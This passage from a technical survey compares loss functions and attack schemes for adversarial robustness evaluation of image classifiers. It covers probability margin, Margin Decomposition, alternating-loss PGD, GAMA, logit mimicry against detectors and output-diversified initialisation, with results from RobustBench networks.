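Xie and colleagues measure the margin between probabilities, $L_{\text{pm}} = p_m - p_y$. Carlini and Wagner's list already contained a targeted version of this loss, but Xie and colleagues analysed its gradient and tested it on recent defences. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{pm}} = p_y\,\nabla_x(-\log p_y) + p_m\,\nabla_x(\log p_m)$$

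The logit margin's gradient adds the untargeted and targeted cross-entropy gradients with equal weight. The probability margin weights the untargeted gradient by $p_y$, the probability of the true class $y$, and the targeted gradient by $p_m$, the probability of the leading wrong class $m$. While $p_y$ is much larger than $p_m$, an attack using the probability margin behaves much like cross-entropy and raises the logits of many wrong classes. The weight on the logit of each other class $i$ is $p_i(p_y - p_m)$, which falls to zero as $p_m$ approaches $p_y$.

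The table shows the derivative of each loss for the ten-class network from the previous section, which assigns probability 0.70 to the true class, 0.10 to the runner-up and 0.025 to each of the other eight. Only the proportions within a row affect PGD.

| Loss | True class | Runner-up | Other eight, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Logit margin | −1.00 | +1.00 | 0 |
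| DLR | −0.12 | +0.30 | −0.18 |
| Probability margin | −0.28 | +0.16 | +0.12 |

In the earlier example, brightening one pixel raised the runner-up's lead at a rate of 1 and lowered the other eight leads at a rate of 0.6 each. The cross-entropy attack darkened that pixel. For the probability margin, the net effect of brightening is $0.16 \times 1 - 0.12 \times 0.6 = 0.088$, which is positive, so an attack using this margin brightens the pixel. Attacks using the other two margins also brighten it.

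The probability margin keeps one weakness of cross-entropy: rounding can erase its whole gradient on networks with very large logit gaps.

### Four losses under the same optimiser

Xie and colleagues compared the four losses on 29 networks from the top of the RobustBench leaderboards: ten for CIFAR-10, eight for CIFAR-100 and eleven for ImageNet. Each attack ran for 100 steps at the usual budgets. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under ordinary PGD for six of the networks. WRN stands for WideResNet, a family of networks, and the two numbers after it give depth and width. Swin-L is a large transformer.

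| Network | Cross-entropy | DLR | Logit margin | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 (92.44% on unaltered images) | 70.31 | 68.31 | 68.22 | 68.10 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 (88.74% on unaltered images) | 68.63 | 68.49 | 67.83 | 67.08 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 (72.58% on unaltered images) | 44.09 | 39.69 | 39.62 | 39.47 |
| ImageNet, mixture of two classifiers | 67.55 | 61.05 | 59.79 | 59.20 |
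| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.47 | 59.80 | 59.31 | 57.97 |
| ImageNet, RWRN-101-2 | 51.02 | 51.65 | 51.22 | 49.67 |

The probability margin was the strongest of the four losses on all 29 networks, but the order of the other three varied. Cross-entropy was the weakest on all 18 CIFAR networks. On ImageNet, DLR was the weakest on eight of the eleven networks, including Swin-L, and cross-entropy beat both DLR and the logit margin on three. Replacing cross-entropy with DLR because DLR had done better on CIFAR-10 would have weakened the test on most of the ImageNet networks.

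Several of the paper's printed differences do not match its own columns. Calculated from the columns, the probability margin's average gain over the best of the other three losses was 0.25 points on CIFAR-10, 0.47 on CIFAR-100 and 1.31 on ImageNet. With APGD as the optimiser, the average on ImageNet was 1.22. One would expect a loss that takes account of every class to gain more when there are more classes, but the ImageNet networks also had different architectures, so the number of classes may not fully explain the larger gain.

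The comparison omits MIFPE, the rescaled cross-entropy. In another experiment in the same study, PGD with MIFPE reduced robust accuracy further than PGD with the probability margin on 28 of the 29 networks. The probability margin therefore improves on the older margins, but it is not the strongest single loss in the study's data.

### When one half of the margin drowns the other

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes one way the logit margin can mislead an attack. The margin's gradient has one part that raises the leading wrong logit and another that lowers the true logit. The paper calls the gradients imbalanced when one part dominates and sends the attack in a poor direction.

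In one example, a classifier has two classes and a single input value, which starts at 0 and which the attacker can move anywhere between −2 and 2. As the value increases, the true class's score falls steeply but stays above the other class's score. As it decreases, the other class's score rises gently and eventually overtakes the true class's. An attack that follows the margin's gradient therefore moves to 2, where the prediction is still correct, and misses the error at −2.

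To measure the effect on real networks, Ma and colleagues look only at the input values where the two parts have opposite signs. They split these into two groups by which part is larger, add up the absolute net gradient in each group, and divide the larger total by the smaller. They warn that this ratio does not measure robustness, because it describes the gradient at one point and may change during the attack.

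A more direct test is to run PGD on each part of the margin separately. On a network with standard adversarial training, the full margin was stronger than either part. On four other defences, Adv-Interp, FeaScatter, Bilateral and Sense, raising the leading wrong logit alone was stronger than using the full margin. On these networks, cross-entropy did about as well as lowering the true logit alone. For one Adv-Interp image, the attack could succeed by moving in a direction that raised the true class's logit, even though both losses favour lowering it.

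Ma and colleagues suspected label smoothing, which Adv-Interp, FeaScatter and Bilateral all use. Label smoothing trains the network to give some probability to the wrong classes. The network learns similar scores for all the wrong classes, and the gradients of those scores become small. To test this, Ma and colleagues trained the same architecture with and without smoothing. Margin Decomposition (MD), described below, is their attack.

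| Training | Label smoothing | Robust accuracy under PGD | Robust accuracy under MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary | yes | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | no | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial | yes | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing appeared to add 5.83 points to the adversarially trained network's robustness under PGD, but this gain disappeared under the stronger attack.

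This problem is easy to miss. Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs of masked gradients, and Ma and colleagues found none of them on the four defences. PGD was stronger than a single-step attack, and it succeeded on every image when the budget was unlimited. Attacks transferred from other networks and attacks that used no gradients were both weaker than PGD. Testing 100,000 random points around each of 1,000 images revealed no errors where PGD had failed.

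### Margin Decomposition

The Margin Decomposition attack of Ma and colleagues splits each run into two stages. For the first 20 of 100 steps, it either raises the largest wrong logit or lowers the true class's logit, alternating between the two across restarts. The remaining 80 steps use the full margin. In each stage, the step size starts at $2\epsilon$ and falls smoothly to zero.

Ma and colleagues tested 17 defences on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for the four defences with the clearest imbalance, with TRADES and standard adversarial training for comparison.

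| Defence | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, logit margin | APGD, DLR | MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Interp | 73.05 | 73.12 | 52.87 | 45.07 |
| FeaScatter | 69.35 | 69.56 | 51.82 | 42.16 |
| Bilateral | 61.20 | 61.50 | 46.36 | 39.39 |
| Sense | 60.61 | 60.68 | 50.54 | 39.91 |
| TRADES | 54.98 | 55.07 | 53.66 | 52.74 |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32 | 51.49 | 51.22 | 44.70 |

On the first four defences, replacing cross-entropy with the logit margin in PGD left robust accuracy almost unchanged, whereas MD lowered it by 21 to 28 percentage points. Giving PGD more computation would not have closed the gap. Adv-Interp's robust accuracy on 1,000 images was still 70.70% under PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps each.

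The comparison does not show how much of MD's advantage comes from splitting the margin, because the attacks also differed in step size. PGD with cross-entropy used fixed steps of 0.8 levels on the 0–255 scale, while MD began with steps of 16 levels. For Adv-Interp, MD improved on PGD by 28 points, and APGD with DLR, which also begins with large steps, improved on it by 20. Ma and colleagues found that MD worked better with larger initial steps, but they did not report a run with MD's step sizes and the full margin throughout, which would settle the question.

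Another experiment shows that the loss also affects an attack's success rate. The SPSA attack estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at random points near the image. Giving it MD's two-stage loss, with the same number of samples and iterations, raised its success rate on 1,000 images from 24.80% to 40.30% against Adv-Interp and from 28.20% to 45.60% against FeaScatter.

The order of the stages had a smaller effect. On Adv-Interp, MD left 45.07% accuracy in its normal form, 45.72% when it used only the separate parts, and 47.08% when the stages were reversed so that the separate parts came last.

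Targeting each wrong class in turn reduces the need for Margin Decomposition (MD). The targeted versions of DLR and MD left robust accuracy on Adv-Interp at 37.53% and 37.54%. They were within 0.1 points of each other on 13 of the 17 defences, and MD was 0.27 to 1.52 points stronger on the other four. But a targeted attack with the plain logit margin and small fixed steps left 66.30% on Adv-Interp, so targeting alone was not enough.

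### The Probability Margin Attack

Xie and colleagues used their loss in this two-stage scheme to create the Probability Margin Attack (PMA). The first stage either raises $p_m$ or lowers $p_y$, and the second maximises $p_m - p_y$. In the main experiments, they ran the attack once, with 25 steps in the first stage and 75 in the second. Under the paper's numbering of restarts, a single run starts by lowering $p_y$. The gradient of $-p_y$ is $p_y$ times the gradient of cross-entropy, so PGD takes the same signed steps for both. This run therefore amounts to 25 steps on cross-entropy followed by 75 on the probability margin.

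PMA left the lowest robust accuracy of all the single attacks on each of the 29 networks, but it beat the best rival by only 0.01 to 0.19 points. The choice of margin mattered much less in this two-stage attack than in plain PGD. The probability margin's median gain over the logit margin was about 0.6 points in plain PGD but only 0.09 in the two-stage attack, although the two-stage gain reached 0.55 on one ImageNet network. Changing the length of the first stage from 15 to 35 steps altered the result by less than 0.1 points on two CIFAR-10 networks.

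PMA was almost as strong as AutoAttack. It was slightly stronger on two networks, tied on one, and at most 0.37 points weaker on the rest. On Swin-B, an ImageNet network, PMA took 718 seconds and AutoAttack took 22,328. Combining PMA with another attack lowers the networks' accuracy a little more.

Xie and colleagues also attacked five of the ImageNet networks on CC1M, a set of a million web photographs. These images have no class labels, so an attack succeeded if it changed the network's original prediction. With 100 steps per attack, robustness was 3.56 to 11.86 points lower under PMA than under PGD with cross-entropy. On the standard ImageNet test images, the same networks showed gaps of 1.89 to 8.90 points in ordinary robust accuracy. Relying on cross-entropy may therefore overstate robustness by more on images unlike those in the standard test.

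### Alternating losses within one run

Cross-entropy can succeed where a margin fails. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, illustrate this with a linear classifier that assigns points in a plane to three classes:

$$z_1 = 0.3x_1 - 0.3x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - 0.01x_2, \qquad z_3 = -0.25x_1 + 0.75x_2$$

The point $(-0.45, -0.8)$ belongs to class 1 and has logits of 0.105, −0.442 and −0.488. Class 2 is narrowly in second place, so the logit margin moves the point towards class 2 and ignores class 3. But the point would have to move 0.72 before class 2 overtook class 1, and only 0.50 before class 3 did. Cross-entropy raises both wrong classes at first, and class 3 soon overtakes class 2 because its lead responds more strongly. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.6, an attack on cross-entropy finds the error and an attack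 on the margin gets stuck. (The paper gives a budget of 0.4, but with its printed numbers no error exists within that distance.)

Antoniou and colleagues propose dividing a PGD run into equal stages, each using a different loss and starting where the previous one ended. They tested 25 networks from RobustBench with 100 steps, a fixed step size of $\epsilon/4$ and no random start. In runs with a single loss, the logit margin was stronger than DLR on all 25 networks and stronger than cross-entropy on 22. Cross-entropy was stronger than the margin on two CIFAR-10 networks and tied with it on one ImageNet network.

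On every network, 50 steps on cross-entropy followed by 50 on the logit margin made a stronger attack than 100 steps on either loss alone. The average gain over the better single loss was 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet. The two kinds of loss complemented each other well on the ImageNet network where cross-entropy and the logit margin tied. Each of those losses left 32.64% accuracy and DLR left 33.16%, while cross-entropy followed by DLR left 29.94%.

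Changing the loss midway through the attack helped only when the losses were different enough. Switching from the logit margin to DLR never changed the result by more than 0.06 points from that of the logit margin alone. This is consistent with the gradients of the two losses, which point in nearly the same direction close to the decision boundary. Antoniou and colleagues also compared a version of their attack that used all three losses with Margin Decomposition, giving both the same decreasing step sizes. Their attack was stronger on 13 of 15 CIFAR-10 networks, by 0.12 points on average over all 15.

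In Xie and colleagues' own tests, the alternating attack was stronger than PGD with the probability margin on 28 of the 29 networks. Switching losses partway through therefore improved the attack more than replacing one margin with a better one.

### A hybrid of cross-entropy and DLR

Al-Najjar and Jelasity apply the same idea to APGD but switch losses much earlier. Before its main loop, APGD computes the loss and gradient at the starting point. Their Variant A uses cross-entropy for this computation and DLR for the main loop, so cross-entropy sets the direction of only the first step. Variant B swaps the two losses.

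Variant A+ adds a few steps before the main DLR loop. Each step maximises the negative of the targeted DLR loss for the class currently ranked tenth, which pushes the image away from that class. This raises the true class's logit relative to that of an unlikely class, so these steps are useful only for finding a better starting point. The attack tracks the share of images whose tenth-ranked class stays the same from one step to the next, and switches to ordinary DLR when that share first changes sharply.

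On a CIFAR-100 network at the 8/255 budget, the attacks gave these results:

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 44.06% | 213 |
| APGD, DLR | 39.59% | 216 |
| Variant A | 39.00% | 215 |
| Variant A+ | 38.94% | 215 |
| Variant B | 43.01% | 215 |
| Targeted APGD | 38.81% | 1,241 |

Variant A+ came within 0.13 points of targeted APGD in about a sixth of the time. Most of the improvement over DLR came from changing the first gradient in Variant A, and the extra steps in A+ added only 0.06 points. Variant B was much weaker than Variant A, but it still beat cross-entropy alone on all eight networks where Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested both.

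The pattern was similar on other datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Network | DLR | Variant A+ | Seconds | Targeted APGD | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 71.61% | 70.74% | 1,372 | 70.73% | 9,897 |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 66.21% | 64.72% | 742 | 64.02% | 4,965 |
| TinyImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 32.52% | 31.40% | 648 | 31.28% | 3,294 |

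Across the 12 networks in the study, Variant A+ was at most 0.18 points weaker than targeted APGD, except on SVHN, where the difference was 0.70 points. The hybrid uses less compute and can therefore replace the targeted attack in most of these tests, but the SVHN result shows that trying each target can still find errors that a single run misses.

### Optimising several losses at once

Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MOS-Attack*, use eight losses at the same time instead of one after another. Four are cross-entropy, the logit margin, DLR and a boosted cross-entropy, $-\log p_y - \log(1-p_m)$. The other four come from automated searches for loss formulas. The attack creates $K$ altered copies of the image and solves

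$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_K}\ \min_{i}\ \max_{k}\ L_i(x+\delta_k)$$

For each loss, the attack takes the highest value that any copy reaches, then tries to raise the lowest of these eight values. One copy can reach the highest value for several losses, so the attack can use fewer copies than losses. It replaces the maximum and minimum with smooth approximations so that every copy receives a gradient, and optimises all copies together with APGD.

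Taking a minimum across losses makes their scale matter, and Guo and colleagues weight all eight equally. The first searched loss is $\sum_i e^{10p_i/\max_j p_j}$. The most probable class alone contributes $e^{10}$, so the loss is always above 22,000, while DLR lies between −1 and 0 on a correctly classified image. As printed, the searched loss would have almost no influence unless the software rescales it.

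Guo and colleagues tested 17 RobustBench networks. With five copies and 50 iterations, the joint attack lowered robust accuracy by 1.85 to 3.78 points more than APGD on cross-entropy with five restarts. This range is calculated from the accuracy columns because three of the printed differences are clearly wrong. A better comparison is an ensemble of eight separate APGD runs, one for each loss. The joint attack was stronger than this ensemble on ten networks and weaker on seven, and the two never differed by more than 0.20 points. The main benefit of joint optimisation is therefore that it takes less computation, since it needs five copies instead of eight runs.

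A single copy did nearly as well, and on the 12 CIFAR-10 networks it was within 0.76 points of the best result from 40 APGD runs, five for each loss. Guo and colleagues also found that 61.3% of the useful copies on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on ImageNet helped to raise all eight losses, which suggests that the losses conflict less than their different formulas imply.

The choice of losses made a large difference. On a CIFAR-10 WRN-70-16, jointly optimising cross-entropy, the logit margin and DLR with one copy left 68.81% accuracy, so it was slightly weaker than APGD with cross-entropy alone, which left 68.57%. It was also weaker than cross-entropy on the other three networks tested. Using three of the searched losses instead, again with one copy, left 66.49% on the WRN-70-16.

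The three familiar losses gave a poor result, but alternating them works well. For what appears to be the same WRN-70-16, Xie and colleagues report 66.35% for the alternating attack, though with 100 steps instead of 50. A fixed compromise between losses may keep the search near a poor maximum, and changing the loss can move it away.

### The same network in several studies

Three of these studies used the same 8/255 budget to attack the same CIFAR-10 network, a WRN-28-10 that classifies 92.44% of unaltered images correctly. The table shows their results, with Guo and colleagues' success rates converted to robust accuracy.

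| Attack | Gradient steps per image | Robust accuracy | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 70.19% | Xie and colleagues |
| APGD, logit margin | 100 | 68.18% | Xie and colleagues |
| APGD, DLR | 100 | 68.17% | Xie and colleagues |
| APGD, probability margin | 100 | 68.00% | Xie and colleagues |
| Eight losses at once, one copy | 50 | 67.75% | Guo and colleagues |
| Eight losses at once, five copies | 250 | 67.51% | Guo and colleagues |
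| PGD, MIFPE | 100 | 67.51% | Xie and colleagues |
| PGD, alternating losses | 100 | 67.46% | Xie and colleagues |
| Variant A+ | 100 | 67.44% | Al-Najjar and Jelasity |
| Margin Decomposition | 100 | 67.42% | Xie and colleagues |
| Probability Margin Attack | 100 | 67.33% | Xie and colleagues |
| AutoAttack | four attacks | 67.31% | Xie and colleagues |

Replacing cross-entropy with any of the three margins lowered the figure by about two points, and the best attacks that combine losses lowered it by nearly another point. Differences of 0.1 points between studies mean little, because Al-Najjar and Jelasity's figure for the first attack in the table is 0.09 points higher than Xie and colleagues'. MIFPE is the only single loss that comes as close to AutoAttack as the combined losses do.

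## Attacks that match or move the whole output vector

Margin losses depend on only a few of the network's scores, but an attack can instead try to move the whole vector of logits or probabilities. Matching attacks pull the vector towards a reference, such as the output for a guide image of another class or the average output for that class. Other attacks push it away from the output for the unaltered image. Changing these distances does not always bring the input closer to being misclassified, so these attacks are most useful early in a search, or when the output itself must have particular properties.

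### Measuring distance between outputs

Let $z$ and $p$ be the logits and probabilities of the altered image, and $g$ and $q$ those of the guide. A matching attack can minimise any of these quantities:

$$\|z-g\|_2^2, \qquad \|p-q\|_2^2, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The last is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Its value depends on which distribution comes first. An attack that pushes the output away maximises its distance from the unaltered image's output.

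The derivative of the squared logit distance with respect to $z_i$ is $2(z_i-g_i)$, so each class contributes to the gradient in proportion to its logit mismatch, however unlikely the class is. For the KL divergence, the derivative is $p_i-q_i$. If the guide's output puts all its probability on class $c$, the divergence is $-\log p_c$, and the matching attack is a targeted attack with cross-entropy.

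Adding the same constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax probabilities. The vectors (0, 6, 2) and (10, 16, 12) give the same probabilities but lie 17.3 apart, so an attack on raw logits may optimize a difference that has no effect on the prediction. Subtracting the mean from each vector avoids this. Most differences in the logits of very unlikely classes also have little effect on the probabilities. For example, (0, 15, −5) and (0, 15, −10) differ by 5 in the third logit, but the third class has a probability below one in a hundred million in both.

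Working with probabilities therefore spares the attack some irrelevant corrections, but it can also remove the gradient. The derivative of the squared probability distance is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i}\|p-q\|_2^2 = 2p_i\Big(p_i-q_i-\sum_j p_j(p_j-q_j)\Big)$$

If the network is almost certain of the true class and the guide's output is almost certain of another, this is close to zero for every class, but the KL divergence still gives a gradient of nearly full strength on both classes.

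### How close is close enough

Suppose the guide belongs to class $c$, and its logit for that class exceeds its logit for the altered image's true class $y$ by a margin $m = g_c-g_y$. With $e=z-g$ as the remaining mismatch,

$$z_c-z_y = m+e_c-e_y \ \ge\ m-\sqrt2\,\|e\|_2$$

The worst case is a mismatch that lowers $z_c$ and raises $z_y$ by equal amounts. If the distance to the guide is less than $m/\sqrt2$, class $c$ therefore scores higher than the true class, and the network misclassifies the image. If $m$ is instead the lead of class $c$ over the runner-up in the guide's output, the same condition guarantees that the network predicts class $c$. The argument also works for probabilities, and by Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence below $(q_c-q_y)^2/2$ guarantees misclassification.

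Getting this close is sufficient for an error but not necessary. In the following example, class 1 is the true class of the image under attack:

| Output | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Distance from guide | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | class 2 |
| Point A | 4 | 3.9 | 2 | 4.52 | class 1, correct |
| Point B | 3 | 3.1 | 0 | 4.63 | class 2, wrong |

The guide's margin over class 1 is 6, so the guarantee holds within a distance of 4.24, and both points lie just outside. A matching attack ranks point A higher because point B has the wrong value for class 3, which doesn't affect the decision. This error cannot occur with a margin loss, because the sign of the loss shows whether the prediction is wrong. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) explains that the same is true of DLR.

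Applying softmax fixes the problem in this example. The distances between probabilities are 0.73 for A and 0.66 for B, which puts B inside the guaranteed radius of 0.69. But distances between probabilities can also be misleading. If the guide's output puts all its probability on class 2, then (0.48, 0.47, 0.05) is nearer to it than (0.30, 0.36, 0.34), although only the second is an error.

A linear classifier from Robey shows how the choice of reference affects a search. It sorts points in a plane into three classes using the logits $(-x_2,\,-x_1,\,x_1)$. The point $(0,-1)$ belongs to class 1 and has logits (1, 0, 0), and the attacker may move it by up to 0.8 in the $\ell_2$ norm. Robey worked out the best moves for cross-entropy and the margin. The other three rows apply the same calculation to logit distances.

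| Objective | Move | Resulting logits | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise cross-entropy | (0, 0.80) | (0.20, 0, 0) | correct |
| Maximise the logit margin | (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | wrong |
| Match a guide with logits (0, −1, 1) | (0.64, 0.47) | (0.53, −0.64, 0.64) | wrong |
| Match a guide with logits (0, −3, 3) | (0.79, 0.15) | (0.85, −0.79, 0.79) | correct |
| Move away from the original logits | (0.80, 0) | (1, −0.80, 0.80) | correct |

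The attack failed with the more confident guide because matching its extreme values for classes 2 and 3 used nearly the whole budget and left little for lowering the true class's logit. Moving the output as far as possible from the original failed for a similar reason.

Matching should therefore be weaker than a margin attack when any misclassification counts as a success and the budget is too small to bring the output near the guide's. This is usually the case with adversarially trained networks. Matching should help when the margin's gradient is flat or misleading and the guide provides a better direction, as may happen with some generative classifiers. It should also help when the wrong output has to look normal.

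### Imitating a normal member of the wrong class

Some defences reject images whose outputs look suspicious, so the attacker has to fool both the classifier and a detector. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) attacked a statistical detector that adds random noise to the image and measures how the logits shift. Ordinary attacks tend to produce fragile errors, so noise raises the true class's logit relative to the predicted class's. The detector compares each shift with the mean and standard deviation for unaltered images, and flags the image if any class gains too much. Its inventors reported that it caught 99% of adversarial examples and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary images.

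Hosseini and colleagues also built a stronger version, a small neural network that takes as input the image's logits and its average logits under noise. The network can learn any regularity in these logits, including ones unrelated to the true class.

Their logit mimicry attack starts by computing two profiles for each class. The profile $h_c$ is the average logit vector of the unaltered images that the network assigns to class $c$, and $h'_c$ is the average for the same images with noise. To move an image into class $c$, the attack minimises

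$$0.25\,\|z(x')-h_c\|_2 + 0.75\,\|z(x'+\eta)-h'_c\|_2$$

where $x'$ is the altered image and $\eta$ is random noise. The altered image should then resemble a typical member of class $c$ both with and without noise.

The test ran 50 steps of targeted PGD, with a budget of 8/255, against a ResNet-56 with 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Every attack fooled the classifier on more than 99% of images. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that each detector caught at one noise level when its threshold was set to flag 1% or 5% of ordinary images.

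| Attack | Statistical test, 1% | Statistical test, 5% | Neural detector, 1% | Neural detector, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 96.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner loss, averaged over noise | 3.6% | 48.8% | 74.9% | 93.5% |
| Logit mimicry | 0.3% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

Making the error resistant to noise defeated much of the statistical test but left other irregularities that the neural detector could find. Mimicry removed those too. At the 5% setting, the detectors flagged mimicry images less often than ordinary ones, presumably because the attack targets the class average output while real images scatter around it. The size of the contrast may depend partly on the comparison attack, because Hosseini and colleagues set it to seek a lead of up to 50 logits, which could make an output look unusual.

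A detector trained on mimicry examples caught 62.7% of them at the 5% setting. Hosseini and colleagues then added the detector's loss to the attack, and the detection rate fell to 1.7%. After 25 rounds of retraining against this adaptive attack, the detector caught 83.1% of plain mimicry examples but only 2.9% of new adaptive ones.

The paper's conclusion that logit statistics cannot reveal adversarial examples goes beyond its evidence, which comes from one dataset and one classifier that was easy to fool. On an adversarially trained network, an attacker with the same budget might not be able to reach a class profile at all.

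Mimicry attacks remain relevant because researchers still propose detectors that inspect the output. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes one that transforms the image slightly and flags it if the prediction changes a lot relative to the network's intermediate features. A mimicry attack on this detector would have to imitate both the logits of ordinary images and their stability under those transformations.

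### The TRADES divergence

TRADES, one of the variants of adversarial training in the earlier comparisons, trains a network to classify unaltered images correctly and to keep its output steady when the image changes. To find the changes that disturb the output most, it runs PGD on the KL divergence:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

Apart from a constant, this objective is cross-entropy with the network's original probabilities in place of the true label. If the network originally gives the correct class a probability near 1, the objective is almost the same as ordinary cross-entropy. Its derivative with respect to logit $i$ is $p_i(x+\delta)-p_i(x)$, which is zero for every class at the unaltered image, so the attack has to start from a slightly altered one.

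The divergence is the objective for the whole run and does not depend on the true label, so maximizing it can make the network more confident in the right answer. Before perturbation, the ten-class network gives 0.70 to the true class, 0.10 to the runner-up and 0.025 to each of the others. One perturbation might give 0.50 to the runner-up, 0.45 to the true class and 0.05 split evenly among the other eight. The network is then wrong, and the divergence is 0.43. Another might raise the true class to 0.982 and lower every other class to 0.002. The network is still right, but the divergence is higher, at 0.66.

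The order of the two distributions matters here. With the altered image's output first, the values are 0.54 for the error and 0.28 for the correct answer, so the attack would choose the error. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) uses this order for one of the attacks in its training procedure.

No published test appears to compare the TRADES objective with ordinary PGD on the same trained network with equal compute. The objective's use in training is only weak evidence that it is a strong test, because an attack can produce useful training images without finding every error within the perturbation budget.

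### GAMA and its fading distance term

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, use distance from the original output only at the start of the search. Their Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA) maximises

$$L = p_m(x')-p_y(x')+\lambda\,\|p(x')-p(x)\|_2^2$$

The first two terms are the probability margin that Xie and colleagues studied four years later. In a 100-step run on CIFAR-10, the weight $\lambda$ falls steadily from 50 to 0 over the first 25 steps, and the remaining 75 steps maximise the margin alone.

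The gradient of the distance term is

$$2\lambda\sum_i \big(p_i(x')-p_i(x)\big)\,\nabla p_i(x')$$

so a class whose probability has already risen receives a further push upwards, and one whose probability has fallen receives a push downwards. Suppose that, in the ten-class example, the true class has fallen from 0.70 to 0.60, the runner-up has risen from 0.10 to 0.12 and a third class has risen from 0.025 to 0.105. With $\lambda=50$, the weights on the gradients of these three probabilities are −10, +2 and +8. The margin adds −1 for the true class and +1 for the runner-up. The attack therefore mainly follows the third class, whose probability is rising fastest, while the margin alone would ignore it. Sriramanan and colleagues compare this effect to momentum.

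They illustrate the idea with the function $1-x(x-2)(x+1)^2$, which has a low peak of 1 at $x=-1$ and a much higher peak of about 5.8 near $x=1.37$. A search that climbs in small steps from $x=-2$ stops at the low peak. Adding $(x+2)^2$, the squared distance from the start, removes the low peak, so the search continues to the right. When the weight of the added term falls to zero, the search settles on the high peak of the original function.

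The term's gradient would be zero if the attack started at the original image, so GAMA first moves every colour value up or down at random by the full budget. (The paper's pseudocode measures distance from this noisy starting point instead of the original image, which would make the gradient zero at the first step after all.)

On ten CIFAR-10 networks, one run of GAMA with 100 steps left robust accuracy 2.1 to 5.4 points lower than PGD with cross-entropy and the same number of steps. It was also stronger than five runs of APGD with DLR on all ten. Most of the gain over PGD does not come from the distance term, however, as a test on a WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES shows:

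| Attack, single run | 100 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 55.61% | 56.70% |
| PGD, logit margin | 54.19% | 55.04% |
| PGD, probability margin | 53.94% | 54.87% |
| PGD, probability margin and distance term | 53.73% | 54.96% |
| Full GAMA | 53.29% | 54.95% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the probability margin accounts for 1.67 of the 2.32 points gained at 100 steps, and the distance term accounts for 0.21. The remaining 0.44 apparently comes from the stronger starting noise. With only 10 steps, Sriramanan and colleagues kept $\lambda$ constant, and the distance term did not help.

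They also plotted cross-entropy during the attack on another TRADES network. It did not rise much until the distance term began to fade, which supports their decision to end the attack using only the margin.

GAMA also gives some indirect evidence about the TRADES divergence. When Sriramanan and colleagues replaced the divergence with a GAMA attack in alternate rounds of TRADES training, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.75% to 49.62% on a ResNet-18 and from 53.18% to 53.32% on a WRN-34-10. The divergence was therefore nearly as useful as the GAMA attack for training, though it may be weaker for testing.

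### Random directions in the output

Random changes to an image's pixels may hardly affect a network's output, so restarting PGD from random points may not make the search explore different routes as intended. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020, *Diversity Can Be Transferred*) found that, on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the logit vectors of different random starting points were only 0.38 apart on average, and only 0.43 apart after two steps of PGD.

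Their output-diversified initialisation (ODI) draws a random vector $w$ with one entry between −1 and 1 for each class. It then takes two steps that maximise

$$w^{\top}\big(z(x')-z(x)\big)$$

Each step has the full size $\epsilon$. This raised the average distance between starting points to 6.41. The attack then drops $w$ and runs PGD on its usual loss, so ODI changes only where the search begins. A multi-targeted attack also moves the output in a different direction on each run, but it always raises the output for one wrong class and lowers it for the true class. ODI does not use the true label and explores a wider range of directions.

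Tashiro and colleagues compared ODI with ordinary random starts, running each attack 20 times with the logit margin as the loss. To keep compute equal, the two ODI steps replaced two of the PGD steps.

| Adversarially trained network | Steps per run | Random starts | ODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, budget 0.3 | 40 | 90.31% | 90.21% |
| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | 20 | 46.06% | 44.45% |
| ImageNet (1,000 images), budget 4/255 | 50 | 43.5% | 42.3% |

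Because both attacks used the same loss, the gain of 1.61 points on CIFAR-10 comes from the starting points alone. But the gain depends on having several runs, because some random directions favour the true class. Tashiro and colleagues found that the first run with ODI was sometimes weaker than an ordinary one.

With longer runs and a decreasing step size, ODI reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 44.00% after 20 runs of 150 steps. A published multi-targeted attack had reduced it to 44.03%, but used 180 runs of 1,000 steps, which is sixty times as many steps in total.

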